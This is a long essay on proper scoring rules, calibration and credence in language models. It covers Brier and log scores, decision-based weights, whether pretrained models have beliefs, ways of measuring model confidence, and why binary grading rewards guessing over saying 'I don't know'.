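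Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia tried to fill the gap with a judgment about order. Suppose the credences in two propositions are 0.3 and 0.6. They judge that credences of 0.6 and 0.9 should count as closer to these than credences of 0.9 and 0.6, because they keep the same proposition more likely, even though the absolute differences add up to 0.6 in both cases. With other assumptions, this again yields the Brier score. In *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, Daoust and Côté-Bouchard respond with a different judgment. If three claims are all true, they find a forecaster who said 1, 1 and 0.1 more accurate than one who said 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and would rather watch the first one's weather channel. Yet the first forecaster does worse on both the Brier score (0.81 against 0.77) and the log score (2.30 against 2.12), where lower is better.

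A derivation by Williams and Pettigrew is more useful to a developer. It requires that if someone has the same credence in every proposition on a list, this credence is most accurate when it equals the proportion that are true. If two of three are true, the best uniform credence is 2/3. (Under the absolute difference it would be 1.) Combined with the assumptions that penalties are continuous and add up across propositions, this requirement picks out exactly the strictly proper measures. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object that an earlier version of the requirement rewards calibration as well as accuracy. Perhaps it does, but a developer may well want both. The requirement applies to a common situation, in which a model gets 80% of its answers right, can't tell which ones are wrong, and so should say "80%" each time.

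### Does valuing accuracy require strict propriety?

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object to combining veritism, the view that accuracy is the only thing of ultimate value in belief, with the view that only strictly proper rules are legitimate measures of inaccuracy. They compare these measures to marking schemes for school exams. Taking marks off for wrong answers discourages guessing, while leaving them unpenalized encourages it. Both schemes reward accuracy, and which is better depends on what else the teacher wants, such as caution in future doctors. They argue that the same holds for inaccuracy measures with powers of 3/2 and 3. Both measures give the best score to perfect credences, the worst to credences that are wrong about everything, and a better score for any move toward the truth. The power of 3/2 encourages boldness and the power of 3 encourages caution, so they conclude that someone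 who values only accuracy has no ground for excluding either.

As a point about accuracy alone, this seems right. The attempts to derive strict propriety all add something, whether immodesty, a choice of distance or calibration. But a developer who wants a cautious model doesn't have to use the power of 3. Under that rule, the best report rises with the credence, so each report corresponds to exactly one credence, as 0.60 does to 0.70. The developer could instead ask the model for its credence, use Joyce's formula to convert that number into the report the rule favors, and apply the same penalty to the result. The model would face the same range of penalties, but its best report would be its actual credence, so the conversion and the penalty together form a strictly proper rule. The developer would keep all of the original rule's caution, and a model that is 70% sure would tell users "70%"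 instead of "60%".

This conversion doesn't work for the absolute difference, because it changes every credence above 0.5 to 1 and every credence below 0.5 to 0. The resulting rule rewards a model only for being on the right side of 50%, so a model that is 51% sure gets the same score whether it reports 51% or 99%.

### Penalties as the cost of bad decisions

Mark Schervish's 1989 theorem gives a different reason for strict propriety. Levinstein illustrates it with Alice's decision whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains, her loss is 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, her loss is 2 with the umbrella and 0 without it. She should carry it if her credence in rain is above 0.4. Since she loses at least 1 in rain whatever she does, her avoidable loss is 3 if she goes without the umbrella in rain and 2 if she carries it on a dry day. Dividing each by their total of 5 gives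 losses of 0.6 and 0.4.

Any choice between acting and not acting on a claim has this form, provided that the choice doesn't affect whether the claim is true. There is a threshold $t$ above which it pays to act. Failing to act on a true claim costs $1-t$, and acting on a false one costs $t$, multiplied by whatever is at stake. Someone who relies on a stated confidence of $q$ fails to act at all thresholds above $q$ and acts at all those below it. If $m(t)$ is the weight of decisions with threshold $t$, the total losses are

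$$\int_q^1 (1-t)\,m(t)\,dt \ \text{ if the claim is true}, \qquad \int_0^q t\,m(t)\,dt \ \text{ if it is false}.$$

Schervish proved that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for a single claim has this form, and that every such formula gives a proper rule. The rule is strictly proper if $m$ is positive almost everywhere. Setting $m(t) = 2$ gives $(1-q)^2$ and $q^2$, the Brier score. Setting $m(t) = 1/(t(1-t))$ gives $-\log q$ and $-\log(1-q)$, the log score.

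The formula also shows which decisions exaggeration makes worse. Suppose a model is 70% sure but says 90%. Its users make the same decisions as they would if it had said 70%, except at thresholds between 70% and 90%. There they act when they should not, and each such decision raises their expected loss by $t - 0.7$. Under the Brier score, these extra losses add up to $(0.9-0.7)^2 = 0.04$.

Levinstein reads $m$ as describing the decisions a person expects to face, combining how likely each threshold is with how much is at stake. A person who can't rule out any threshold will evaluate her credences with a strictly proper rule. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reject pragmatic defences of this kind because some inaccurate credences are useful and some accurate ones are pointless. Their objection is fair if the aim is to explain the value of truth. A developer, however, trains a model for other people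 to use and usually doesn't know their thresholds. Honest probabilities serve both a user who might see a doctor if the chance of a serious illness is 2% and one who might publish a claim only at 95%. This seems to be the best argument for training on a strictly proper rule, and it doesn't depend on whether accuracy has value for its own sake.

Levinstein assumes that the decision-maker has coherent credences and maximises expected utility, so his argument can't also show that credences should be coherent.

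### Brier or log?

In 2011 *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* found no clear criterion for preferring one proper rule to another, and in 2025 *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* still described the literature on the choice as very sparse. Schervish's weights do show how the rules differ. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that the log score spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold. Thresholds between 99% and 99.9% therefore count about as much in total as those between 90% and 99%. Under the Brier score, the higher range counts a tenth as much as the lower one.

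Suppose that 80% of a set of claims are true, and that each of three models states the same confidence for all of them.

| Confidence stated every time | Average Brier penalty | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.20 | 1.38 |

The Brier and log scores both rank the honest 80% first, but they rank the other two models in opposite orders. The model that says 0.5 misleads its users at thresholds between 50% and 80%, and the model that says 0.999 misleads them between 80% and 99.9%. Near the top of the second range, the log score's weight is about 1,000, while the Brier score's weight is 2 at every threshold. For claims like these, a model that is always certain gets a lower Brier penalty than one that always says 0.5, but under the log score, any constant confidence above about 96% gets a higher penalty than always saying 0.5.

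*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends the log score where false confidence would be catastrophic, since a false claim at 99% has a log penalty of 4.6 and a Brier penalty of only 0.98. This is sensible if decisions depend on whether a probability is above or below some extreme threshold, but they don't always. Levinstein would pay much more for insurance if the chance of a house fire were 1% than if it were 0.01%, but would treat chances of one in a million and one in ten million alike. The log score keeps adding weight towards the extremes even where such differences no longer matter. For rain, Levinstein thinks most decisions depend on whether the chance is above or below roughly 50%, which favours the spherical score, a strictly proper rule with most weight in the middle. The log penalty also has no upper limit, so when a developer adds the log score to a reward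 for correct answers, an answer that is less likely to be correct can earn more, as Damani and colleagues show.

Developers can design their own scoring rule instead of choosing from a short list of named ones. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses weights of the form $t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$ to score an AI agent's running estimates of its chance of completing its task. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, the weight is greatest at 25%. That would suit an operator who hands a task to a person once its chance of success falls to about that level.

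In experiments, the choice between Brier and log has mattered less than these examples might suggest. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Its average Brier penalty fell from 0.186 to 0.165 under either rule. When they repeated the training with three random seeds, the log-trained models had a slightly lower Brier penalty than the Brier-trained models, at 0.1651 against 0.1662. Across seeds, the Brier-trained models consistently drew more relevant information into their forecasts, while the log-trained models had less bias and less random noise. The worst of the five rules in the main comparison put nearly all its weight on thresholds around the middle. The model trained with it had an average gap between stated probability and frequency of 9.5 percentage points, only slightly smaller than the 11 points before training,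 though this comes from a single run.

*REHEARSE* (2025), which has models play 50 rounds of a scored confidence game before they answer, also found that the log and Brier rules gave nearly the same calibration. But neither result settles whether the choice between the two rules matters at extreme probabilities. Turtel and colleagues limited all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which capped the log penalty at about 6.9, and their questions were uncertain enough that forecasts near either limit would rarely be justified.

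### Models that cannot reach the truth

If one forecaster reports the true probabilities, every strictly proper rule ranks it first in expectation. Real forecasters are never that good, and *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that strictly proper rules can then rank them differently. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) describes the choice between rules as a choice of which type of imperfect forecast to prefer.

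The Brier and log scores can disagree even when no one is overconfident. Levinstein's example of a baseball fan carries over to models with limited capacity. A team wins half its games. Knowing who is pitching always changes its chance of winning to either 75% or 25%. Another source reveals the result in a fifth of cases and gives no information in the rest. A model that can learn to use only one of these will be perfectly calibrated with either, as long as it reports honestly. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.1875 with the pitcher and 0.20 with the other source, while its expected log penalties are 0.562 and 0.555 respectively. Brier training would therefore favour using the pitcher, which gives some information about every game, while log training would favour the source that reveals a fifth of the results.

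Some forecasters do better than others under every strictly proper rule. For example, a calibrated forecaster who always says 80% or 20% has a lower expected penalty than a calibrated forecaster who always says 60% or 40% about the same games. Where the rules disagree, developers could train on the one that matches the decisions they care about. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020) found that this helps only when the model is flexible enough for the rule to reward what it is designed to reward. With that flexibility, the benefit grows as the model's assumptions depart further from the truth.

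### Averages and attitudes to risk

A strictly proper score guarantees honest reports only from someone who minimises her expected penalty. Under the Brier score, someone who is 70% confident but wants her worst possible penalty to be as small as possible will report 0.5, which fixes her penalty at 0.25. If large penalties bother her disproportionately and she minimises the expected square of the penalty, she will report about 0.57. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* describes an earlier result that, for one kind of risk-averse forecaster, the log score leads to the smallest departures from honest opinion.

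Ordinary training adds up penalties over many examples, which builds in no attitude to risk of this kind, but a developer can introduce one by accident. In group relative policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method, a model gives several answers to a question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides the scores by their standard deviation within the group. Turtel and colleagues left out this step because it makes the strength of the learning signal depend on which forecasts the model happened to produce.

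Suppose a model's forecasts cluster around 70%, and 70% is correct. Under the Brier score, each event that happens pulls the forecast up with a strength of 0.6, and each event that fails to happen pulls it down with a strength of 1.4. Since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4, the pulls balance and the forecast stays at 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all pulls equally strong. Upward pulls then outnumber downward pulls seven to three, so the forecast drifts away from the correct value toward 100%, as it would under the absolute difference.

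## Does next-word prediction give a model beliefs that aim at truth?

The log score is a strictly proper rule, so it rewards accuracy about whatever proposition it scores. In pretraining, it scores propositions about which word comes next.

Suppose a corpus contains many passages that ask whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. It isn't, but 70% of the writers answer "yes" and the other 30% answer "no". If a model gives "yes" a probability of $q$ at that point, its average loss is

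$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q).$$

The average loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is about 0.61. A model that gave "yes" a probability of only 0.1, because that answer is false, would have an average loss of 1.64. If the Wall were visible from the Moon and people wrote exactly the same things, neither figure would change.

Facts affect the loss only through what people write. People mostly write that Paris is the capital of France because it is, so a model that predicts their text well also learns many truths. But when writers make predictable errors, the loss rewards the model for predicting them.

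The figure of 0.7 also depends on context. Suppose three quarters of the passages come from web forums, where 90% of writers answer "yes", and the rest come from astronomy textbooks, where 10% do. A model that can tell the two apart minimizes its average loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 in a forum and 0.1 in a textbook, which reduces that loss from 0.61 to 0.33. Both numbers are correct predictions about text, but nobody could have both as their credence about the Wall at the same time.

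The Brier score, another strictly proper rule, would have the same target, since it is also lowest at 0.7. Developers use the log score partly because, when there are more than two possible outcomes, it is essentially the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what occurred. The Brier score needs the probability of every alternative, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoided this problem by scoring each token separately. When they trained translation and summarisation models from scratch, the log score still worked best. But fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, an early open model, with the Brier score raised its English-to-German translation score from 25.4 to 29.2 on a measure of overlap with human translations. So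 the choice of rule can change what an imperfect model learns, but all these rules reward it for matching the text.

### Can a text predictor have beliefs?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. They are replying to some critics who conclude that a model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict sequences of words. In their view, this confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching the goal. Evolution favours reproduction, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains because doing so helps them reproduce.

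Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that a model may represent the world and still doubt that a purely pretrained one believes anything. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief is a state that represents the world and is defective if it is false.
2. What makes an internal state of a trained model defective depends on what training optimises the model to do.
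3. Pretraining optimises it only to predict text.
4. So falsehood alone is no defect in the states of a purely pretrained model, and none of them is a belief.
5. Fine-tuning can reward truthful answers, which gives the states a further job and lets them become beliefs.
6. A model that aims at true beliefs should have credences close to the truth, so the accuracy arguments apply to it.

The first premise separates belief from states such as imagining. Someone who believes she is head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken if she isn't, even if the belief makes her more confident in the kitchen, whereas someone who only imagines it makes no mistake. The fourth step applies even to a model that has a detailed internal picture of the world. If a simpler but inaccurate picture made the text easier to predict, that picture would fulfill its function.

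Human feedback is only one way to make a model's states aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues also suggest connecting the model to a camera, or pretraining it on text that developers chose because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough, because what matters is the purpose of the states. Once the states aim at truth, they apply Joyce's theorem and conclude that the model ought to be coherent. A purely pretrained model need not be coherent, because people contradict one another and a good predictor of their text should reproduce the contradictions.

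They don't extend the argument to conditionalization, because they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. This seems too cautious, since a document in the prompt can change a model's answers for the rest of a conversation, and it is at least natural to treat that document as evidence.

### Does fine-tuning supply the aim?

The argument works only if fine-tuning rewards truth, and human raters can at best reward what they believe to be true. Hofweber and colleagues mention this worry, but in their conclusion they still count RLHF as fine-tuning for truthfulness. If most raters think that the Wall is visible from the Moon, they will tend to reward the answer "yes". By the argument's own test, a state that helps produce that answer is doing what training optimised it to do, so its standard of correctness is the raters' approval.

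One could reply that developers intend RLHF to reward truth, even if raters sometimes fail to. Hofweber and colleagues give weight to intention when they require text that is true by design. But a company may also pretrain a model intending to produce a truthful assistant. If intentions set the standard, that model has beliefs before any fine-tuning, and the contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning disappears. If the standard is what training actually rewards, RLHF meets it only where raters prefer true answers to false ones. Training against answer keys and software tests fits the argument better, provided the keys are correct.

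Even a reward that perfectly tracks true answers doesn't give a model an incentive to have accurate credences. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and has an internal confidence of 0.6 in the better one. Raising that confidence to 0.95 wouldn't change its answer or its reward. Such a reward therefore favours ranking the true answer first, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy under a strictly proper measure. Joyce's theorem concerns the stronger requirement, so truthful answers alone aren't enough for the theorem to apply.

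Treating models and people differently is also difficult to justify. The chef's false belief is defective even though it helps her, so usefulness does not set the standard for human beliefs. Evolution would also have favoured false beliefs that helped people reproduce. If truth can still be the standard for human beliefs, it is hard to see why usefulness for prediction should set the standard for a model's states. Perhaps human beliefs acquired the function of being true because they usually help by being true. Much of what a pretrained model represents could have acquired that function in the same way, since representing Paris as the capital of France helps it predict text largely because writers get this right.

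Some states of a pretrained model may therefore have truth as their standard. A developer can use the accuracy arguments without settling whether they do. The dominance theorem holds for any list of numbers, and a developer whose users want accurate probabilities has a reason to train for them either way. But a report can be honest only if the model has something like a credence for it to match.

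Experiments can't easily settle whether fine-tuned models follow norms of rationality. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model that contradicts itself may be failing to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be accurately predicting contradictory text. In a companion study, they trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose consistency they could control. Its probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was.

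### Turning word probabilities into credences

A credence attaches to a whole proposition, while a language model assigns probabilities to words. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model a yes-or-no question. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection.

Suppose that after "Is it the case that $p$?" a model gives a probability of 0.45 to "yes", 0.05 to other forms of assent such as "sure", 0.20 to "no" and 0.05 to other forms of dissent. The remaining 0.25 goes to replies that avoid the question. Taking the 0.45 as the model's credence would ignore "sure". The total for assent, 0.50, is still too low, because a quarter of the probability went to replies that say nothing about $p$. So Hofweber and colleagues divide the probability of assent by the probability of assent or dissent:

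$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)} = \frac{0.50}{0.50+0.25} \approx 0.67.$$

Using only the words "yes" and "no" gives 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69, which may be close enough in practice.

They leave out answers such as "I am quite sure that $p$". Whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence is a separate question, and counting them towards the credence would partly settle it by definition. For a similar reason, the formula doesn't require the credences in $p$ and not-$p$ to add up to 1. If coherence is to be a norm that a model can break, the account must allow a model to have incoherent credences.

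The formula gives a number for any model, even one that, on Hofweber and colleagues' view, has no beliefs. For the purely pretrained model in the Great Wall example it gives 0.7, the share of writers who answer "yes", and in a forum it gives 0.9. The account also measures only what they call revealed belief. If a model has worked out that the true answer to a question is "yes" but has learned to answer "no", the formula assigns it a credence near 0 in "yes". Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the account fails for models that can lie. It is a poor standard for honesty because the credence comes from the same answer that the developer wants to check.

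### What else could count as a credence?

People who want to know someone's credence can pay her according to a Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this fails with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. They propose looking for beliefs inside the model instead, and set four requirements for a belief, which an internal state can meet to different degrees.

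The first criterion for treating a model's internal state as a belief is accuracy on questions where the model ought to know the truth. Someone interpreting an unknown language likewise starts by assuming that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and doesn't start with monetary policy. The second criterion is coherence, which includes giving the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Third, the state should represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a method for detecting it in statements about cities also works for statements about medicines. Finally, the model has to use the state in producing its output.

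Accuracy and coherence together are too weak, because a state that represents what most people believe could also be accurate about settled facts and fairly coherent. Only claims that most people get wrong, like the one about the Great Wall, would distinguish it from a state that represents what is true. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

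Some of the best evidence that models use their confidence comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The models' confidence in the first round predicted when they would abstain in the second, with an effect roughly ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations tested. The researchers then altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Pushing the activity in a "high confidence" direction made the model abstain less, and pushing it the other way made it abstain more.

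That direction may partly represent readiness to answer, though. Kumaran and colleagues derived it by comparing questions on which the model was far more confident in its best answer than in abstaining with questions on which it was almost equally confident in both. Adding such a difference would likely affect abstention. The experiment still shows that the model uses an internal state that varies with its confidence, which a probe alone cannot show.

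### How far do the candidates agree?

Researchers estimate a model's confidence in four main ways. They can read the probabilities of its output tokens, as Hofweber and colleagues do, or ask it to state its confidence. They can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or train a probe on the model's internal activity. If the model had a single credence and all four methods measured it well, the results should be roughly the same.

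In small models, different measures of confidence agree poorly. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, agreement among ten samples and probes in five models from the Qwen2.5 family, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the probes was only 0.09. They also asked for stated confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. The correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25.

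The models reported confidence of 90% or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but in about 27% of those cases they passed when they could have answered for points. For a model that is really 90% sure, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points for answering and zero for passing. The one purely pretrained model in the study used almost only two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea".

All three measures were available for 842 questions. The models answered 28% of them correctly, so a constant confidence of 28% would have a Brier penalty of about 0.202. The table shows miscalibration, which adds to this penalty, separately from resolution, which reduces it. Resolution is the degree to which a measure separates right answers from wrong ones.

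| Measure of confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated (verbal labels) | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

After Ghosh and colleagues rescaled stated confidence, it was well calibrated, mainly because it stayed close to the average. Agreement among samples was worse calibrated but had twice the resolution, which gave it the lowest penalty.

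These results don't establish that samples and probes measure the same belief. The two agreed moderately in most cases, but Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probes to predict whether samples would disagree, so the training itself accounts for some of the agreement. On factual questions, a simple classifier given only the words of the question usually did as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became useful. At that layer, the probe may be identifying hard questions without detecting any doubt about the answer.

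*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Probes on the same questions score a right answer above a wrong one in about 60% to 80% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models seem to hold information about their own reliability that their stated confidence does not reflect.

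Kumaran and colleagues found something similar in larger models. Token probabilities and stated confidence each helped to predict whether a model would abstain, after controlling for the other, although stated confidence was worse at predicting whether the answer was right. Internal activity just before the answer contained more information than either. They conclude that token probabilities and stated confidence each reflect only part of a richer internal state.

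The measures can also differ in how they respond to the same evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o supporting passages of varying quality. When a passage reached the right answer through luck or bad reasoning, confidence measured by token probability and by sampling rose slightly, but stated confidence did not change significantly. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 92% while getting 24% right. With a correct worked explanation in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 97%, but its stated confidence rose only to 99%, far too small a change to match the improvement. These are old models, and the frontier models in Potash's tests gave much more coherent numbers, so the measures may also agree better in frontier models.

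Accuracy alone doesn't determine which of the four is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists different earlier studies that favour stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement among samples, and finds that the ranking can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even for identical answers. Agreement among samples also shares a weakness with the token probabilities that produce the samples. It measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can consistently repeat a popular misconception.

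Probes at least don't depend on the model's answers, and there is some evidence that they find states that matter to its behaviour. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* estimates how firmly a model holds a claim from how often the claim's probability stays high when considered together with other claims the model doesn't reject. A model might be as sure that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which would make its belief about Oslo less stable. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable claims moved more than others with similar probabilities when a user challenged the model. Making the probabilities coherent typically took a correction of only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject.

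Together, these studies support the idea that models have internal confidence more strongly than the idea that a single number can capture it. A claim like "the model is 60% sure" is incomplete without the method used to measure that confidence. This makes it hard, with current methods, to test a model's honesty by simply comparing its report with its credence.

### Why true text still produces false statements

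Hofweber and colleagues also suggest that pretraining on text chosen for its truth could give a model beliefs. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model pretrained on an error-free corpus should still be expected to assert falsehoods, whether or not it has beliefs.

They start with an easier-looking task, in which a classifier has to say whether a given response is valid. Half the test items are valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, the classifier accepts a response when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 then says that

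$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model generates errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the rate at which the classifier misclassifies responses. The number of valid responses, $|V|$, is usually far smaller than $|E|$. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration about text, which is the difference between the share of training text that the classifier accepts and the share of the model's own output that it accepts.

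The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model must generate that error with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice the error's weight in the test. If it rejects valid responses, the argument relies on calibration, which requires the model to generate rejected responses about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Each rejected response has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones can contribute a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest must come from errors.

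Suppose that a person's birthday never appears in the training data and, for now, that the model has to name a date. It has no reason to prefer any date, so it gives each of the 365 a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

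The model's probabilities in this example are exactly what its evidence supports. The falsehood arises when the model turns a spread of probabilities into one flat statement. A weather forecaster would do the same if, on days when she was 70% sure of sun, she announced "sun" seven times out of ten and "no sun" the other three, instead of giving the probability. Over many such days, she would announce sun as often as it was sunny, but she would often be wrong.

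Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the accepted responses by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that at $s = 1$ the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $s$ has size $\delta$. If $\delta$ were not zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. A $\delta$ of zero is a weak kind of calibration, since even a model that gave all responses equal probability would have it. It concerns how often the model produces certain texts, not whether any confidence the model states is calibrated.

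A second theorem, Theorem 3, covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps a model guess the answer. The training data may now also contain "I don't know", which counts as valid. Let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the share of training examples that give a fact the data state only once. For $N$ training examples, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

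where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated model should give a wrong birthday at least about 20% of the time. The correction terms matter for small corpora. With a million examples the guaranteed rate is only about 8%, and with a billion it is about 19%.

Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, matter because of Alan Turing's idea about sampling. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all, and the share of singletons estimates how often the next item will be new. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models forget the facts they saw once. To show that the bound is nearly tight, Kalai and colleagues describe a model that remembers every answer it has seen. When asked about someone new, it answers "I don't know"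 as often as that answer appears in the training data for such questions, and otherwise picks a date at random. This model is perfectly calibrated about text, but its error rate is still close to the singleton rate.

The theorem fits birthdays unusually well, but it gives a lower limit on only one kind of error and doesn't explain every hallucination. References to books and articles tend to appear in many places, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are less reliable than databases at storing such details.

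Hallucination is not inevitable, as Kalai and colleagues stress in a summary for OpenAI, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A model that always said "I don't know" would never state a false birthday. But it would abstain far more often than the people who wrote the training data, so $\delta$ would be large and the pretraining loss higher than it needs to be. A model that avoids hallucination is therefore likely to be poorly calibrated about text. Whether later training produces such a model depends partly on how developers grade "I don't know".

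## When does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing?

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model loses nothing by guessing. Under a binary reward, the expected score of an answer is the probability that it is right. A guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. In their Nature article, Kalai and colleagues state the general result that abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer key. The proof requires only a finite list of possible answers, at least one of which is correct. Some answer on the list must then have a positive probability of being right, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

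Under right-or-wrong grading, the best policy is to give the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%. If it always gives the first, it earns 0.70 on average. If it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, as a pretrained model does, it earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Binary rewards therefore discourage a model from picking its answers at random, but they encourage it to assert its best guess, however poor that guess is. They also favour a precise guess over a vague answer that is true. A model that is fairly sure of the season but not the date scores better by saying "September 30" than "sometime in autumn", because only a date can match the answer key.

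The incentive to guess rather than say "I don't know" grows with the chance that the guess is right, so it is weak when that chance is very small. Suppose a model guesses one person's unknown birthday eight times during group relative policy optimization, which compares several answers to the same question. The chance that at least one guess is right is only about 2%. If none is right, all eight score zero, as an abstention would, and training reinforces neither guessing nor abstaining.

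### The value of true and false beliefs

Philosophers studied a similar choice long before anyone graded language models. Carl Hempel in 1962, and Easwaran and Kevin Dorst more recently, scored plain beliefs in the way already described, with $R$ for a true belief, $-W$ for a false one and 0 for suspending judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these values Jamesian, after William James, whose essay "The Will to Believe" (1897) treats finding truth and avoiding error as separate aims. Someone with credence $p$ in a claim expects a value of $pR - (1-p)W$ from believing it. This is above zero exactly when

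$$p > \frac{W}{R+W}.$$

The result supports the Lockean thesis, which says that a person should believe a claim when her credence is above some threshold and suspend judgment when it is below. (John Locke suggested in 1689 that belief is nothing more than sufficiently high credence.)

Hempel set $R$ and $W$ to 1, which puts the threshold at one half. Easwaran and Dorst allow any values above zero. A binary reward treats a false answer like no answer, so it sets $W$ to 0 and the threshold to 0. Easwaran and Dorst exclude this because it would make a false belief no worse than having no opinion. Here epistemic utility theory does give a reason to criticise this common training objective, one that doesn't depend on strict propriety or the dominance theorem.

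### From penalties to thresholds

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-L$ for a wrong answer. If we put answering in place of believing, this is the Jamesian scheme with $R = 1$ and $W = L$. The abstention threshold, the probability of being right above which answering pays, is therefore

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score for answering at 60% | Expected score for answering at 80% |
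|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving credit of $t$ for abstaining. With a threshold of 0.75, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns these into 1, 0 and −3. The 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly pairs this threshold with a penalty of 2 instead of 3. Some human exams also penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

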